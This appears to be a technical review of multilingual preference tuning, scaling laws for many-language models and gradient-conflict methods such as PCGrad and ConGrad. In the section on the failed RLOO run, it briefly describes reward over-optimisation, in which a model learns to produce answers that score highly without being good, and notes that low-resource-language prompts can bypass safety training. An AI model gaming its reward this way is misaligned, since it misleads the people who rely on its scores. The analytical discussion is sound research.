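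Under RLOO, the English win rate rose even on the fixed budget, from 47.5% with 50,000 English prompts to 53.0% with about 2,200. Dang and colleagues read this as positive transfer, but part of the rise may reflect a poor starting point. English-only RLOO did worse in English than any other RLOO run, and when the judge compared it directly with English-only DPO in English, it won 37.5% of the comparisons and lost 46.5%. The 5.5-point rise is also only about one standard error.

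### Five languages or 23?

Adding the first four languages under RLOO had the largest effect in the experiment, raising the average margin from 7.5 to 18.6. The average win rate was highest with these five languages, at 54.4%, and slipped to 54.0% and 53.4% with 23 languages. Even if all 4,600 comparisons behind each average were independent, a difference between two of these averages would have a standard error of about one point, so the win rate could easily have leveled off at five languages rather than peaked.

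It also disappears on XLSum, a summarisation test on which the team evaluated the same models in 15 of the languages. The average RLOO margin over the original model was 22.2 with English only, 34.9 with five languages, 45.4 with 23 languages on the same budget, and 42.2 with the largest mixture. DPO gained much less, with margins of 10.9, 7.1, 12.1 and 19.2 for the same four mixtures. The summarisation results would lead a developer to choose 23 languages rather than the five favoured by the chat results.

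Much of the RLOO gain reached languages that the tuning data left out:

| Tuning data | Unseen languages | DPO: won | lost | margin | RLOO: won | lost | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 22 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 2.0 | 46.3 | 39.3 | 7.3 |
| 5 languages | 18 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 19.4 |

After tuning on five languages, RLOO's win rate in unseen languages was 11.6 points above DPO's, though the paper's introduction gives the largest such lead as 8.3. The two rows of the table cover slightly different languages, but removing four languages from the average can't explain a jump from 7.3 to 19.4.

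The unseen languages did at least as well as the seen ones. The averages imply a mean margin of about 15.7 for the five languages in the RLOO training data and 19.4 for the 18 that were not in it. Little of what the model learned from German and Vietnamese prompts seems to have been specific to those languages. It may have learned something more general, such as answering the whole question. Dang and colleagues suggest that training on freshly generated answers helps a model generalise beyond its training prompts. That would fit this result, because in RLOO the model adjusts its own way of answering, while in DPO it learns from the wording of two other models.

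But RLOO also ran with a learning rate ten times that of DPO, and with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for DPO. The two values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable, because the effect of the RLOO penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Still, some of RLOO's advantage may come from moving the model further from its starting point.

Direct comparisons mostly confirm RLOO's advantage over DPO. Averaged over 23 languages, RLOO beat DPO by 4.0 points on the English-only data, 12.6 on five languages, and 9.1 and 6.2 on the two 23-language mixtures. However, with 200 prompts and a model as judge, the ranking of two methods can depend on what they are compared with. After training on 230,000 prompts, DPO beat the original model in English by 26.5 points and RLOO beat it by 18.0, yet RLOO beat DPO by 15.0 when their English answers were compared side by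 side.

Gains were more even across languages under RLOO than under DPO. In the largest runs, RLOO's margins over the original model were positive in all 23 languages, ranging from 7.0 in French to 36.0 in Hindi. DPO's margins ranged from −10.5 in Spanish to 26.5 in English, and were close to zero in Russian, Czech and Greek. The gains don't follow the amount of text available in each language, since Hindi did very well under both methods and Spanish did worst under DPO.

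Preference tuning changed scores little on tests with fixed answers. Average losses on the knowledge and mathematics tests were small, and the average score on three commonsense reasoning tests was 67.6 before tuning, 67.7 after DPO and 67.8 after RLOO. Of the tuned models, the team tested only those trained on 230,000 prompts in 23 languages. The results show that preference tuning in many languages can be done with little loss of skill, but without an English-only model for comparison, they don't show whether the number of languages affects that loss.

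The best RLOO model won an average of 72.4% of comparisons with Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model of similar size, across 23 languages. In English, however, it won only 37.5% and lost 59.0%.

### What a non-English pair may teach

In the DPO data, the reward model ranked the translated answer below the directly written one 91% of the time. This is roughly what Dang and colleagues intended, since they wanted to steer the model away from translationese. They say that in most cases the ranking is a proxy for which answer was translated.

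A Turkish preference pair usually contrasts natural Turkish with text translated from English, so DPO can lower its loss by making translated-sounding text less likely. English pairs contain no translated answers, so training on them can't have this effect. This makes it harder to explain why the average DPO win rate rises from 43.3% with English data to 47.0% with 23 languages. The cause may be the variety of languages or the added contrast between natural and translated text. Because the judge favours fluent answers, a model that had only learned to avoid translated-sounding text would score better.

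That explanation is an inference, and some of the results don't fit it well. If translated answers were useful negative examples, the five-language DPO run should have clearly improved German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, which had 10,000 pairs each. Their average margin was about 4.4, hardly better than the 3.8 for languages with no pairs. The answer pairs also can't explain the RLOO results, because RLOO never trained on them. The reward model might still penalise translated-sounding text in Aya's own answers, but the contrast there would be much weaker.

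The losing answer also usually came from the weaker model, so Command R+ might have won most comparisons even without any translation. The paper doesn't give its win rate in English. Separating the effect of translation from that of model strength would require pairs in which the same model wrote both answers and only one was translated.

The main check on the reward model is its agreement with GPT-4-Turbo, which averaged 87.3% (84.4% in Turkish, 91.0% in Portuguese). The same imbalance weakens this check, because the team measured agreement on answers by Command and Command R+. If both judges preferred the Command R+ answer 91% of the time and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on $0.91^2 + 0.09^2$, or about 84%, of pairs. The reward model could therefore agree with GPT-4-Turbo on most of these lopsided pairs and still judge close ones poorly. RLOO depends on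 close pairs, because it compares two answers from the same model.

### The run that got worse

In seven of the eight runs, the model was best at the end of training, after two passes through the data. In the eighth, RLOO on 230,000 prompts, performance dropped markedly after half a pass. Dang and colleagues suspect reward over-optimisation, in which a model trained against a reward model for long enough learns to produce answers that score highly without being good. For instance, an answer in Greek might score highly for confident phrasing that a Greek reader would find odd.

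They also suggest why more languages might make this worse. Other researchers had shown that prompts in low-resource languages can bypass language models' safety training. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they may have similar weak spots, and a run that covers 23 languages with many prompts in each is more likely to hit them.

Dang and colleagues do not test this explanation. In over-optimisation, the reward model's scores keep rising while an independent judge's ratings fall. They report the drop in performance but not how the reward changed. If the reward also fell, unstable training would be a more likely cause, perhaps due in part to the high learning rate or the light penalty for drifting from the original model.

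Even if over-optimisation was the cause, the experiment doesn't show that the number of languages was responsible for it. The large run began to fail after half a pass through its 230,000 prompts, which is 115,000 prompts. The smaller RLOO runs went through 50,000 prompts twice, so they stopped at 100,000, before reaching that point. An English-only run might have failed there too, and continuing one past 115,000 prompts would have been a simple test.

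Because of the early failure, the last row of the results table is only weak evidence that RLOO cannot use more multilingual data. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, which for this one must come from about halfway through the first pass. By then the model had seen roughly 5,000 prompts per language once, while the model in the smaller 23-language run had seen 2,200 prompts per language twice. The two RLOO models had therefore done almost the same amount of training, so their similar scores of 54.0% and 53.4% are unsurprising.

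### Seven languages on a narrower task

Later work has tried preference tuning in several languages on tasks where a program can check the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *MACRO*) trained models to write counterfactual explanations, which are small edits to a text that change the model's own classification of it. For example, if a model labels a sentence about a football match as sport, the task might be to change a few words so that the model labels it as politics. A valid explanation changes the label, and a minimal one does so with few edits.

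They used DPO on four open models, Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion. The data covered English, German, Chinese, Arabic, Swahili, Vietnamese and Russian, with 600 preference pairs per language for one dataset and 800 for another. Each model wrote several candidate edits of a text in that text's language. A formula scored edits higher if they changed the label, did so more decisively and altered less of the text. The best and worst edits became a preference pair. The batches rotated through the languages so that each got an equal share of the updates.

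Tuning raised the share of valid explanations by 12.55% in relative terms, averaged over models, languages and datasets, compared with prompting the same models without tuning. The edits also stayed slightly closer to the original text. Validity fell in only two of the 56 combinations of model, language and dataset. Both involved the smaller Qwen model on the first dataset, where validity fell from 0.81 to 0.72 in Chinese and from 0.49 to 0.41 in Swahili. These drops could reflect interference, but they could also be due to chance.

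Both candidates in a pair came from the model itself in the same language, so translation can't explain the gains. Some of the improvement came from fewer basic failures, as tuned models returned the input unchanged 58% less often and answered in the wrong language about 50% less often. DPO's validity was only 1.3% higher on average than that of instruction tuning on the winning edits alone, so most of the validity gain did not depend on preferences.

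In a small additional experiment, Wang and colleagues gave non-English edits a higher score if they matched the English one, as measured by how readily a translation model could get from one to the other. This reward generally harmed the results, even in English, where validity on the first dataset fell from 0.74 to 0.57. A few scores rose, including validity in Swahili and Russian on that dataset. Wang and colleagues dropped the idea, partly because English was often not the language in which a model produced its best edits. The harm came from tying the other languages to English, since DPO on all seven languages without that tie had helped almost everywhere. The main comparison includes no model tuned on English alone, so it can't show whether tuning on seven languages was better than tuning on one.

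### More languages in reinforcement learning for search

The clearest sign that additional languages can hurt comes from a different kind of training. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia in several languages. For the larger of their two datasets, they trained on 1,000 questions in each of eight languages. Each question has a known answer, so instead of a learned reward model they used a rule that compares the model's reply with that answer.

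Qi and colleagues started with GRPO, an online method that, like RLOO, compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO normally groups answers to one wording of a question. Qi and colleagues grouped answers to the same question in different languages, so that a poor Finnish answer is compared with a good English one. They also subtracted a penalty when wrong answers in a group resembled each other, to stop the model from settling on one mistake.

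With this method, results improved as the training data covered more languages. With the methods Qi and colleagues compared it to, results typically rose and then fell, or just fell. They fell most in English, French and Italian, and stayed fairly stable in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. This resembles the English decline that Dang and colleagues saw with DPO, and it raises the same question of whether the extra languages displaced English examples, which Qi and colleagues do not make clear. The models were already much better at English, French and Italian, so they had more to lose in those languages.

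The benefit of more languages therefore depended on a method designed to use them. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset recovered 63.2% of the three-character sequences in the correct answers, averaged over languages, compared with 50.8% for ordinary multilingual GRPO with the same search procedure. In tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the groups shared across languages with ordinary ones lowered the score from 57.0 to 45.7, and removing the language-coupled part of the reward lowered it to 42.2.

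The methods also differed in training stability. Under ordinary multilingual GRPO, the reward collapsed from about step 160 while the model's answers grew longer and longer. Qi and colleagues say that their method also became unstable as they added languages, until they introduced the penalty for shared mistakes. So online training in many languages can break down even without a reward model to exploit. Here the reward fell, whereas under over-optimisation it would rise. The failed RLOO run on Aya 23 may have been either kind of breakdown, and a plot of its reward after the first 115,000 prompts would help show which.

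## Do languages compete for the model's capacity?

The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 got slightly worse at API calling with more languages, possibly because it ran out of capacity. All languages share one fixed set of parameters. Some of what those parameters store is useful in every language, such as how to add two numbers, and some is useful in only one or a few, such as Turkish suffixes or Bengali spelling. With a handful of languages, each benefits from what the others add to the shared knowledge. As the number grows, language-specific knowledge needs more of the network, until there isn't enough capacity for all of it and quality falls.

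If languages compete for the model's capacity, larger models should be less affected. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, where models learn far more about each language than they do in tuning.

### From 7 languages to 100

The phrase "curse of multilinguality" comes from Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. To prepare for developing XLM-R, a Facebook model that learned to fill in hidden words in 100 languages, they trained smaller models on between 7 and 100 languages. They evaluated these models on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

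Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and the 100-language model scored 67.7%, compared with 71.8% for the 7-language model. Conneau and colleagues then widened the network as they added languages, using internal vectors of 768 numbers for 7 languages, 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language model, but the wider 100-language model was still less accurate.

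The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the vocabulary. Every model had the same 150,000 tokens, so with 100 languages there were fewer for each. In a separate test on 100 languages, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised average accuracy by 2.8%, even though the rest of the network was made smaller to keep the total number of parameters constant. Too small a vocabulary can therefore limit a multilingual model, as can too few parameters.

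The widening experiment shows that extra parameters can make up for the loss, but not that a shortage of parameters caused it. A wider model would probably do better whatever the cause, and the 7-language model it was compared with had the original width. Each new language also reduced the others' share of the training batches. The final XLM-R, which had 550 million parameters and was trained on much more text, came close to strong English-only models on English tests while covering 100 languages.

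In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) added text in other languages without removing any in the language they were testing. They pretrained more than 10,000 models covering over 250 languages, varying the amount of text in the test language, the amount of added text, the similarity of the added languages and the model size. In low-resource languages, a moderate amount of added text helped as much as having up to 33% more text in the language itself. Languages with similar syntax helped most, while overlap in vocabulary made little further difference.

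Chang and colleagues found that adding text in other languages consistently hurt performance in high-resource languages. With larger datasets, it began to hurt low-resource languages too, which they attribute to limited capacity. Displacement is a poor explanation, because the added text didn't replace any of the original. But their largest models had 45 million parameters, about a thirteenth the size of the smallest Qwen-3.

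### A scaling law that counts languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They pretrained them on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each language, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

$$L - L_\infty = \underbrace{A\,K^{\phi}N^{-\alpha}}_{\text{size term}} + \underbrace{B\,K^{\psi}D_t^{-\beta}}_{\text{data term}}$$

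$L$ is the loss in one language, where lower is better. $K$ is the number of training languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D_t$ the number of training tokens in that language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The size term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the data term is the loss due to limited data. $A$, $B$ and the exponents are constants estimated from the runs. With one language, both powers of $K$ equal 1 and the formula reduces to the usual single-language law.

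Longpre and colleagues estimate $\phi$ at 0.11 and $\psi$ at −0.04. Because $\phi$ is positive, adding languages raises the size term, which reflects competition for capacity. It also lowers the data term for a given amount of text in the test language, since $\psi$ is negative, and this is positive transfer.

Suppose a developer wants to multiply the number of languages by $r$ without raising the loss in any of them. The cheapest way is to return each term to its old value. For the size term, $K^\phi/N^\alpha$ stays the same if $N$ grows by $r^{\phi/\alpha}$. The same reasoning for the data term gives

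$$\frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}, \qquad \frac{D_t'}{D_t} = r^{\psi/\beta}, \qquad \frac{D_{\text{tot}}'}{D_{\text{tot}}} = r^{1+\psi/\beta}$$

where $D_{\text{tot}}$ is the total over all languages. Longpre and colleagues don't print $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for this fit, but their published multipliers imply that $\phi/\alpha$ is about 0.243 and $\psi/\beta$ about −0.273.

If a developer has a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens in each of 10 languages, and wants to cover 40 languages, the model must grow by a factor of $4^{0.243}$, or 1.4, to 2.8 billion parameters. Each language needs $4^{-0.273}$, or 68.5%, of its former data, which is 6.85 billion tokens. Total data rises by a factor of 2.74 to 274 billion tokens, and training compute, which is proportional to parameters times tokens, rises by a factor of about 3.8. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a shorter account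 also called *ATLAS*, say that doubling the number of languages requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much total data.

The same coefficients show how the loss changes if the developer does not enlarge the model. The last two columns of the table give each part of the loss relative to its value with 10 languages.

| | Parameters | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Size term | Data term |
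|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 languages | 2 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 languages, fixed budget | 2 billion | 2.5 billion | 100 billion | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 40 languages, added data | 2 billion | 10 billion | 400 billion | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| 40 languages, cheapest way to keep the loss | 2.8 billion | 6.85 billion | 274 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On a fixed budget, the size term and the data term both rise by about 16%, so having less data matters as well as crowding. With added data, the size term still rises by 16%, but the data term falls by 5%. The net effect depends on how much each term contributes to the loss.

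If the original model had the combination of size and data that reaches its loss with the least compute, the size term would make up about a quarter of the loss above $L_\infty$. The two changes would almost exactly cancel, so adding 30 languages would leave the loss on the first 10 almost unchanged. If the model were small for the amount of data, so that the size and data terms each made up half, the loss above $L_\infty$ would rise by more than 5%. This fits what Chang and colleagues found in very small models, where added languages did more harm as the datasets grew.

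Longpre and colleagues held total tokens fixed when they plotted the penalty relative to single-language models. The loss rose steadily with the number of languages, and making the model larger reduced the penalty more than adding tokens did. These curves combine crowding with displacement, and only the fitted formula separates them. The formula fits well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.87 (1 is a perfect fit), but this does not prove that the size term measures crowding.

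The kinds of languages also changed along with their number. When going from 32 to 50 languages, Longpre and colleagues dropped Czech, Danish and Finnish, among others, and added languages such as Bambara, Ewe and Samoan. Because every language had an equal share of the mixture, models may also have seen the same text many times in languages with little data, and this version of the law does not account for that repetition. These differences may explain some of the apparent disadvantage of having 50 languages.

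### Similar languages and shared concepts

If language-specific needs cause the crowding, more similar languages should interfere less with each other. Longpre and colleagues tested this with two-billion-parameter models trained half on one language and half on another. They counted how many tokens each bilingual model needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed exactly twice as many, so the second language neither helped nor hurt, and a negative score means it needed more.

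Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, meaning the bilingual models needed about 2.23 times as many tokens. Pairs that don't share one averaged −0.39, or about 2.39 times as many. The languages in most pairs therefore slowed each other down, although close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 of the scores directly and predicted the others from runs that used less compute. The scores improved as models got larger, as we would expect if languages compete for capacity.

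Other pretraining results fit the argument less well. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues report that the loss for a language family depends only on its own share of the training data. If Romance languages make up 20% of the text, their loss should be the same whether the other 80% comes from one family or ten, whereas crowding should make ten families harder to accommodate than one. Longpre and colleagues tested this law on language mixtures left out of the fitting, where it reached an $R^2$ of 0.70. A version of their own law that gave separate weights to particular partner languages reached 0.82. The other languages therefore seem to matter, but a law that considers only a language's own share still predicts loss fairly well.

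Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, asked how much room many languages need in principle. Language models represent words and sentences as vectors, or points in a space with many dimensions. Bafna and colleagues set two conditions for a good multilingual space:

- Every language has the same ranking of similarities between concepts. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "bark", then "Katze" is closer to "Hund" than to "bellen".
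- A word is closer to its translation than to any word for a different concept.

They prove that the number of dimensions this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof builds such a space by joining a vector $z_c$ for the concept to a second vector $u_\ell$, of length $r$, for the language:

$$x_{c,\ell} = \frac{z_c \oplus u_\ell}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \cos(x_{c,\ell},\,x_{c',\ell}) = \frac{\cos(z_c,\,z_{c'}) + r^2}{1+r^2}$$

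The symbol $\oplus$ concatenates two vectors, and the concept vectors have length 1. All German words carry the same language vector, so it changes their similarity scores but not their ranking. The language vectors need only be distinguishable and close enough together to keep translations near each other. The number of such vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so 7,000 languages need as few as 30 extra dimensions, compared with the 1,024 dimensions of XLM-R's vectors.

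The theorem counters the idea that the space itself fills up, but it assumes that all languages can share one set of concepts, and it doesn't show that training will find such an arrangement. It also counts dimensions rather than parameters. A model still needs parameters to turn a Turkish sentence into the right vector, and $N$ in the scaling law includes those parameters. In small training runs, Bafna and colleagues saw quality fall as they added languages, but it fell less under favourable training conditions, so they attribute the curse to data and training conditions.

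### Does the limit carry over to tuning?

None of these experiments involved instruction or preference tuning. Longpre and colleagues use "finetuning" to mean further training on raw text in a single language.

Tuning uses far less data. The largest mathematics mixture that Dhaliwal and colleagues used had 100,000 worked solutions. If each solution has 300 tokens, which is a guess, the mixture has 30 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 42 billion in the bilingual comparison above. The model has much less to store, and Longpre and colleagues found less interference at lower token counts.

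A language also takes up most of the capacity it needs during pretraining, before tuning starts. Qwen-3 tuned only on English still contains the Spanish and Japanese it learned in pretraining, so leaving those languages out of tuning does not free the parameters they use. Tuning may mostly teach the model when and how to use what it learned in pretraining. That would explain why Shaham and colleagues could improve 11 languages with 40 examples, and why Kew and colleagues got nonsense in Greek from a model pretrained on little Greek. But neither experiment measured how much new knowledge tuning added, and the argument is weaker for long tuning runs that teach a new skill.

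The results with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) point the same way. In Chen and colleagues' runs, joint models did better relative to single-language ones under LoRA than under full tuning, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters and languages should therefore compete more for them. A shortage of trainable parameters can't easily explain this pattern. However, this isn't a direct test of capacity, because the frozen network still supplies most of the model's ability.

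Tuning might also repair some of the harm done in pretraining. In *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), a search model pretrained on 11 languages did better than one pretrained on 29. It kept its lead after tuning on MS MARCO, a set of English search queries, but the lead shrank after further tuning on data in the 11 languages. The 29-language model still had enough capacity to recover part of the loss. It may have done so at the expense of the other 18 languages, in which case the languages would still be competing for capacity.

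The main evidence that the limit carries over comes from Dhaliwal and colleagues' runs, where the only clear decline was in the smallest model. They advise limiting the number of languages for models of up to 1 billion parameters on structured tasks such as API calling. This advice goes beyond their results, because the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 did not show the same clear decline.

Above 1 billion parameters, accuracy in high-resource languages levelled off rather than fell. This is evidence against a severe capacity limit, but ten languages may be too few to reveal a mild one. Under the pretraining law, the size term for $K$ languages equals that of a single-language model with $N/K^{\phi/\alpha}$ parameters. For ten languages, the divisor is 1.75, so an 8-billion-parameter model would have the size term of a 4.6-billion-parameter one. Positive transfer or the extra training that comes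 with each language could easily mask such a loss.

Dhaliwal and colleagues' regression gives a rough estimate of how much such a loss of capacity would reduce accuracy. A tenfold increase in model size is associated with a gain of 30.2 points, so a model 1.75 times smaller should lose about 7 points. Yet going from one training language to ten was associated with a gain of 3.6 points. Either the benefits of extra languages and longer training outweighed a loss of about 7 points, or the loss from tuning on more languages is much smaller. The second seems more likely, because a smaller model has also learned less in pretraining, and tuning on more languages doesn't undo that learning in the same way.

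The regression can't test the capacity argument, which implies that adding languages affects small and large models differently. The regression has one coefficient for model size and another for the number of languages, so its estimated effect of adding languages is the same for a 0.6-billion-parameter model as for an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Separating capacity from data

The missing experiment would tune several sizes of one model family on the same mixtures, with equal data per language and many more than ten languages. Ji and Chen tested up to 52 languages on a single model size, and Dhaliwal and colleagues tested five models on at most ten languages.

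A workable version would have five test languages and mixtures of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 languages, each including those five. The baselines would be five models, each tuned on one test language alone. With four model sizes and every run done three times, that makes 120 runs. Dhaliwal and colleagues did 220, although the runs with 50 or 100 languages would be much longer than theirs.

For each test language, let $S_1(N)$ be the score of a model of size $N$ tuned on that language alone, and $S_K(N)$ its score after joint tuning on $K$ languages. The cost of the other languages is

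$$I(K,N) = S_1(N) - S_K(N)$$

Displacement does not affect $I$, because the test language has the same data in both runs. If capacity is the limit, $I$ should increase with $K$ and decrease with $N$, and smaller models should start to lose performance at fewer languages. Repeating the mixtures with a fixed total amount of data would then show how much further performance falls when adding languages also leaves less data for each one.

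The single-language baselines would need as many updates as the joint models, or longer training could hide a decline caused by adding languages. The languages added at each step should be similar in data quality and relatedness, unlike those in the *ATLAS* mixtures. Test sets would also need to be larger. With 2,000 questions per language, the 95% uncertainty in the difference between two models is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a moderate decline.

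Larger models also start from better pretraining, so a smaller performance loss at 8 billion parameters could reflect better knowledge of the languages rather than more capacity. Varying the number of trainable LoRA parameters within one pretrained model would help check this. If the performance loss stayed the same regardless of model size and the number of trainable parameters, conflicting updates or poor data would be a more likely cause than limited capacity.

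## Can learning one language undo learning in another?

Even a model with plenty of capacity can get worse in one language while it trains on another, if the two languages need opposite changes to the same parameters. A French example may lower a weight that a Turkish example has just raised. Researchers often cite this conflict as the cause of negative interference, and they can look for it directly during training.

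### How one update helps one language and hurts another

At each training step, the examples in a language push the parameters in some direction. Call it $g$, the direction in which that language's loss falls fastest. The longer $g$ is, the more steeply the loss falls. (Strictly, the gradient points the opposite way, uphill, but reversing every sign changes none of the results below.) If training moves the parameters a small distance along $d$, with step size $\eta$, the loss in language $i$ changes by about

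$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_i \approx -\eta\,(g_i\cdot d)$$

The language improves if $g_i\cdot d$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

$$\cos\phi_{12} = \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|} < 0$$

A cosine of 1 means that training on either language changes the model in the same direction. At 0, a small training step on one language leaves the other unchanged, and at −1 the two changes are in opposite directions.

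In a model with only two parameters, the gradients for languages 1 and 2 might be $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1.8, 2.4)$. Their lengths are 1 and 3, and the cosine between them is −0.6, so they conflict. Ordinary joint training follows their sum, $(-0.8, 2.4)$, which lowers the first parameter. Language 1 gets worse because it improves when that parameter rises.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

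$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2 = (0.64,\ 0.48), \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1 = (0,\ 2.4)$$

The new sum is $(0.64, 2.88)$, which improves both languages. The table gives $g_i\cdot d$ for each direction $d$, and a positive number means that language $i$ improves.

| Direction of the step | Language 1 | Language 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.80 | 7.20 | 6.40 |
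| PCGrad, (0.64, 2.88) | 0.64 | 5.76 | 6.40 |

With these numbers, PCGrad redistributes the progress without increasing the total. Language 2 improves by a fifth less, which lets language 1 improve too.

Language 2 dominates the plain sum because its gradient is three times as long. If both gradients had length 1, with the same angle between them, $g_2$ would be $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and both languages would improve by 0.4. At a cosine of −0.6, language 1 gets worse only if language 2's gradient is more than $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, times as long as language 1's.

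Unequal data can make one language's gradient longer than another's. If a batch has three examples in language 2 for every one in language 1, and each example contributes equally to its language's gradient, the language 2 gradient is three times as long. Giving each language equal weight removes this cause, but a language in which the model does badly may still have a longer gradient.

Weak conflicts can also add up. Suppose 23 languages have gradients of equal length, and the English gradient has a cosine of only −0.05 with each of the other 22. The effect on English is then proportional to $1 - 22\times 0.05 = -0.1$, so English gets slightly worse. This could produce the drop in English that Dang and colleagues saw under DPO, although replacing English data with data in other languages could too.

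Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to do harm when they also differ greatly in length and the loss surface is sharply curved. On such a surface, a full step helps the dominant task less than its gradient suggests and hurts the other task more. They stress that conflict alone does no harm, because the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. Their experiments used images and simulated robots, not languages.

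*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and depends on projecting the gradients in random order. The paper takes this as a sign that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right. With three or more languages, projecting one language's gradient to remove a conflict with the third can bring back its conflict with the second.

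### Do unrelated languages conflict more?

The best measurements of conflict between languages come from machine translation. *Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2020) trained models with 375 million parameters to translate between English and 25 other languages. Every 1,000 steps, it compared the languages' gradients on 3,000 sentences that had the same meaning in every language, so differences in content could not cause the conflicts.

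Related languages had similar gradients, with clear clusters for language families and a smaller one for Slavic languages. Training English–French translation alongside one other language produced better French when that language's gradients were closer to the French ones. This fits the idea that conflicting gradients do harm, but related languages also share vocabulary and grammar, which could improve French regardless of gradient similarity.

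Removing the conflict is a stronger test. In a smaller experiment with four languages, Wang and colleagues measured translation from English in BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations:

| Training | French | Czech | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model per language | 41.8 | 24.8 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| One joint model | 37.2 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Joint model with PCGrad | 37.7 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 18.2 |

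Joint training lowered scores in the high-resource languages, French and Czech, by more than four points each, while Hindi and Turkish gained eight or nine. PCGrad recovered only 0.5 points of the drop in French. Most of that drop therefore came from something PCGrad doesn't remove, such as limited capacity.

PCGrad rarely acted in the larger experiment either, because many pairs of languages already had positive cosines. The team's own method, Gradient Vaccine, also acts on those pairs. It raises the similarity of two languages' gradients, such as those for French and Spanish, when that similarity falls below the pair's usual level. One version raised the French score to 38.8, closing about a third of the gap to the separate model.

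### Using conflict to choose preference pairs

Li and colleagues' method, ConGrad, applies the idea to preference tuning. Full PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each language at every step, which takes a great deal of memory in a large model. ConGrad instead leaves the updates alone and uses conflict to choose which answer pairs the model trains on. It builds on the rounds of self-scored answers described earlier:

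1. In the first round, the model trains on all its pairs. ConGrad keeps a running average of the gradients for each language $\ell$ and updates it with each batch: $G_\ell \leftarrow \gamma G_\ell + (1-\gamma)\,g_\ell$. The decay factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old batches fade.
2. PCGrad then projects each language's average off any others that it conflicts with, in random order. The sum of the results is the "consensus" direction.
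3. In the next round, the model writes and scores new answers. For each new pair, ConGrad computes the gradient which that pair alone would produce, and its cosine with the consensus.
4. In each language, ConGrad keeps the half of the pairs with the highest cosines, and DPO trains on those.

Ten running averages for an 8-billion-parameter model would take 160 GB at two bytes per number, so ConGrad compresses them. It stores the average for each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 64 hold 1/32 as many numbers. For each batch, ConGrad multiplies the thin matrices together, adds the new gradient and compresses the result again, one weight matrix at a time.

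The compressed gradients had an average cosine of about 0.8 with the originals, which was accurate enough for ranking pairs. Reducing the width from 64 to 8 lowered the final win rate only from 73.2% to 71.9%, but a width of 4 lowered it to 67.5%. On Gemma 2 2B, five rounds took about 69 minutes with ConGrad and 62 without. These figures are from the version published in March 2026. In their 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues compressed the gradients with fixed random projections, and some scores differ.

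The experiment covered Italian, Chinese, Portuguese, English, Korean, Spanish, German, Arabic, Japanese and French. GPT-4o compared the tuned models' answers with those of the model before tuning. The table gives the average win rate in the best of five rounds.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| One language per model, 1,000 prompts each | 66.1 | 49.1 |
| Ten languages together, 100 prompts each, all pairs | 66.5 | 59.5 |
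| Ten languages, random half of the pairs | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| Ten languages, half with the largest reward margin | 70.6 | 67.7 |
| Ten languages, half closest to the consensus (ConGrad) | 73.2 | 69.2 |
| Ten languages, half furthest from the consensus | 64.3 | 57.8 |

The last Gemma figure is from the first round, before filtering began. With filtering, that model never got above 56.7%.

### Did ConGrad remove interference or bad pairs?

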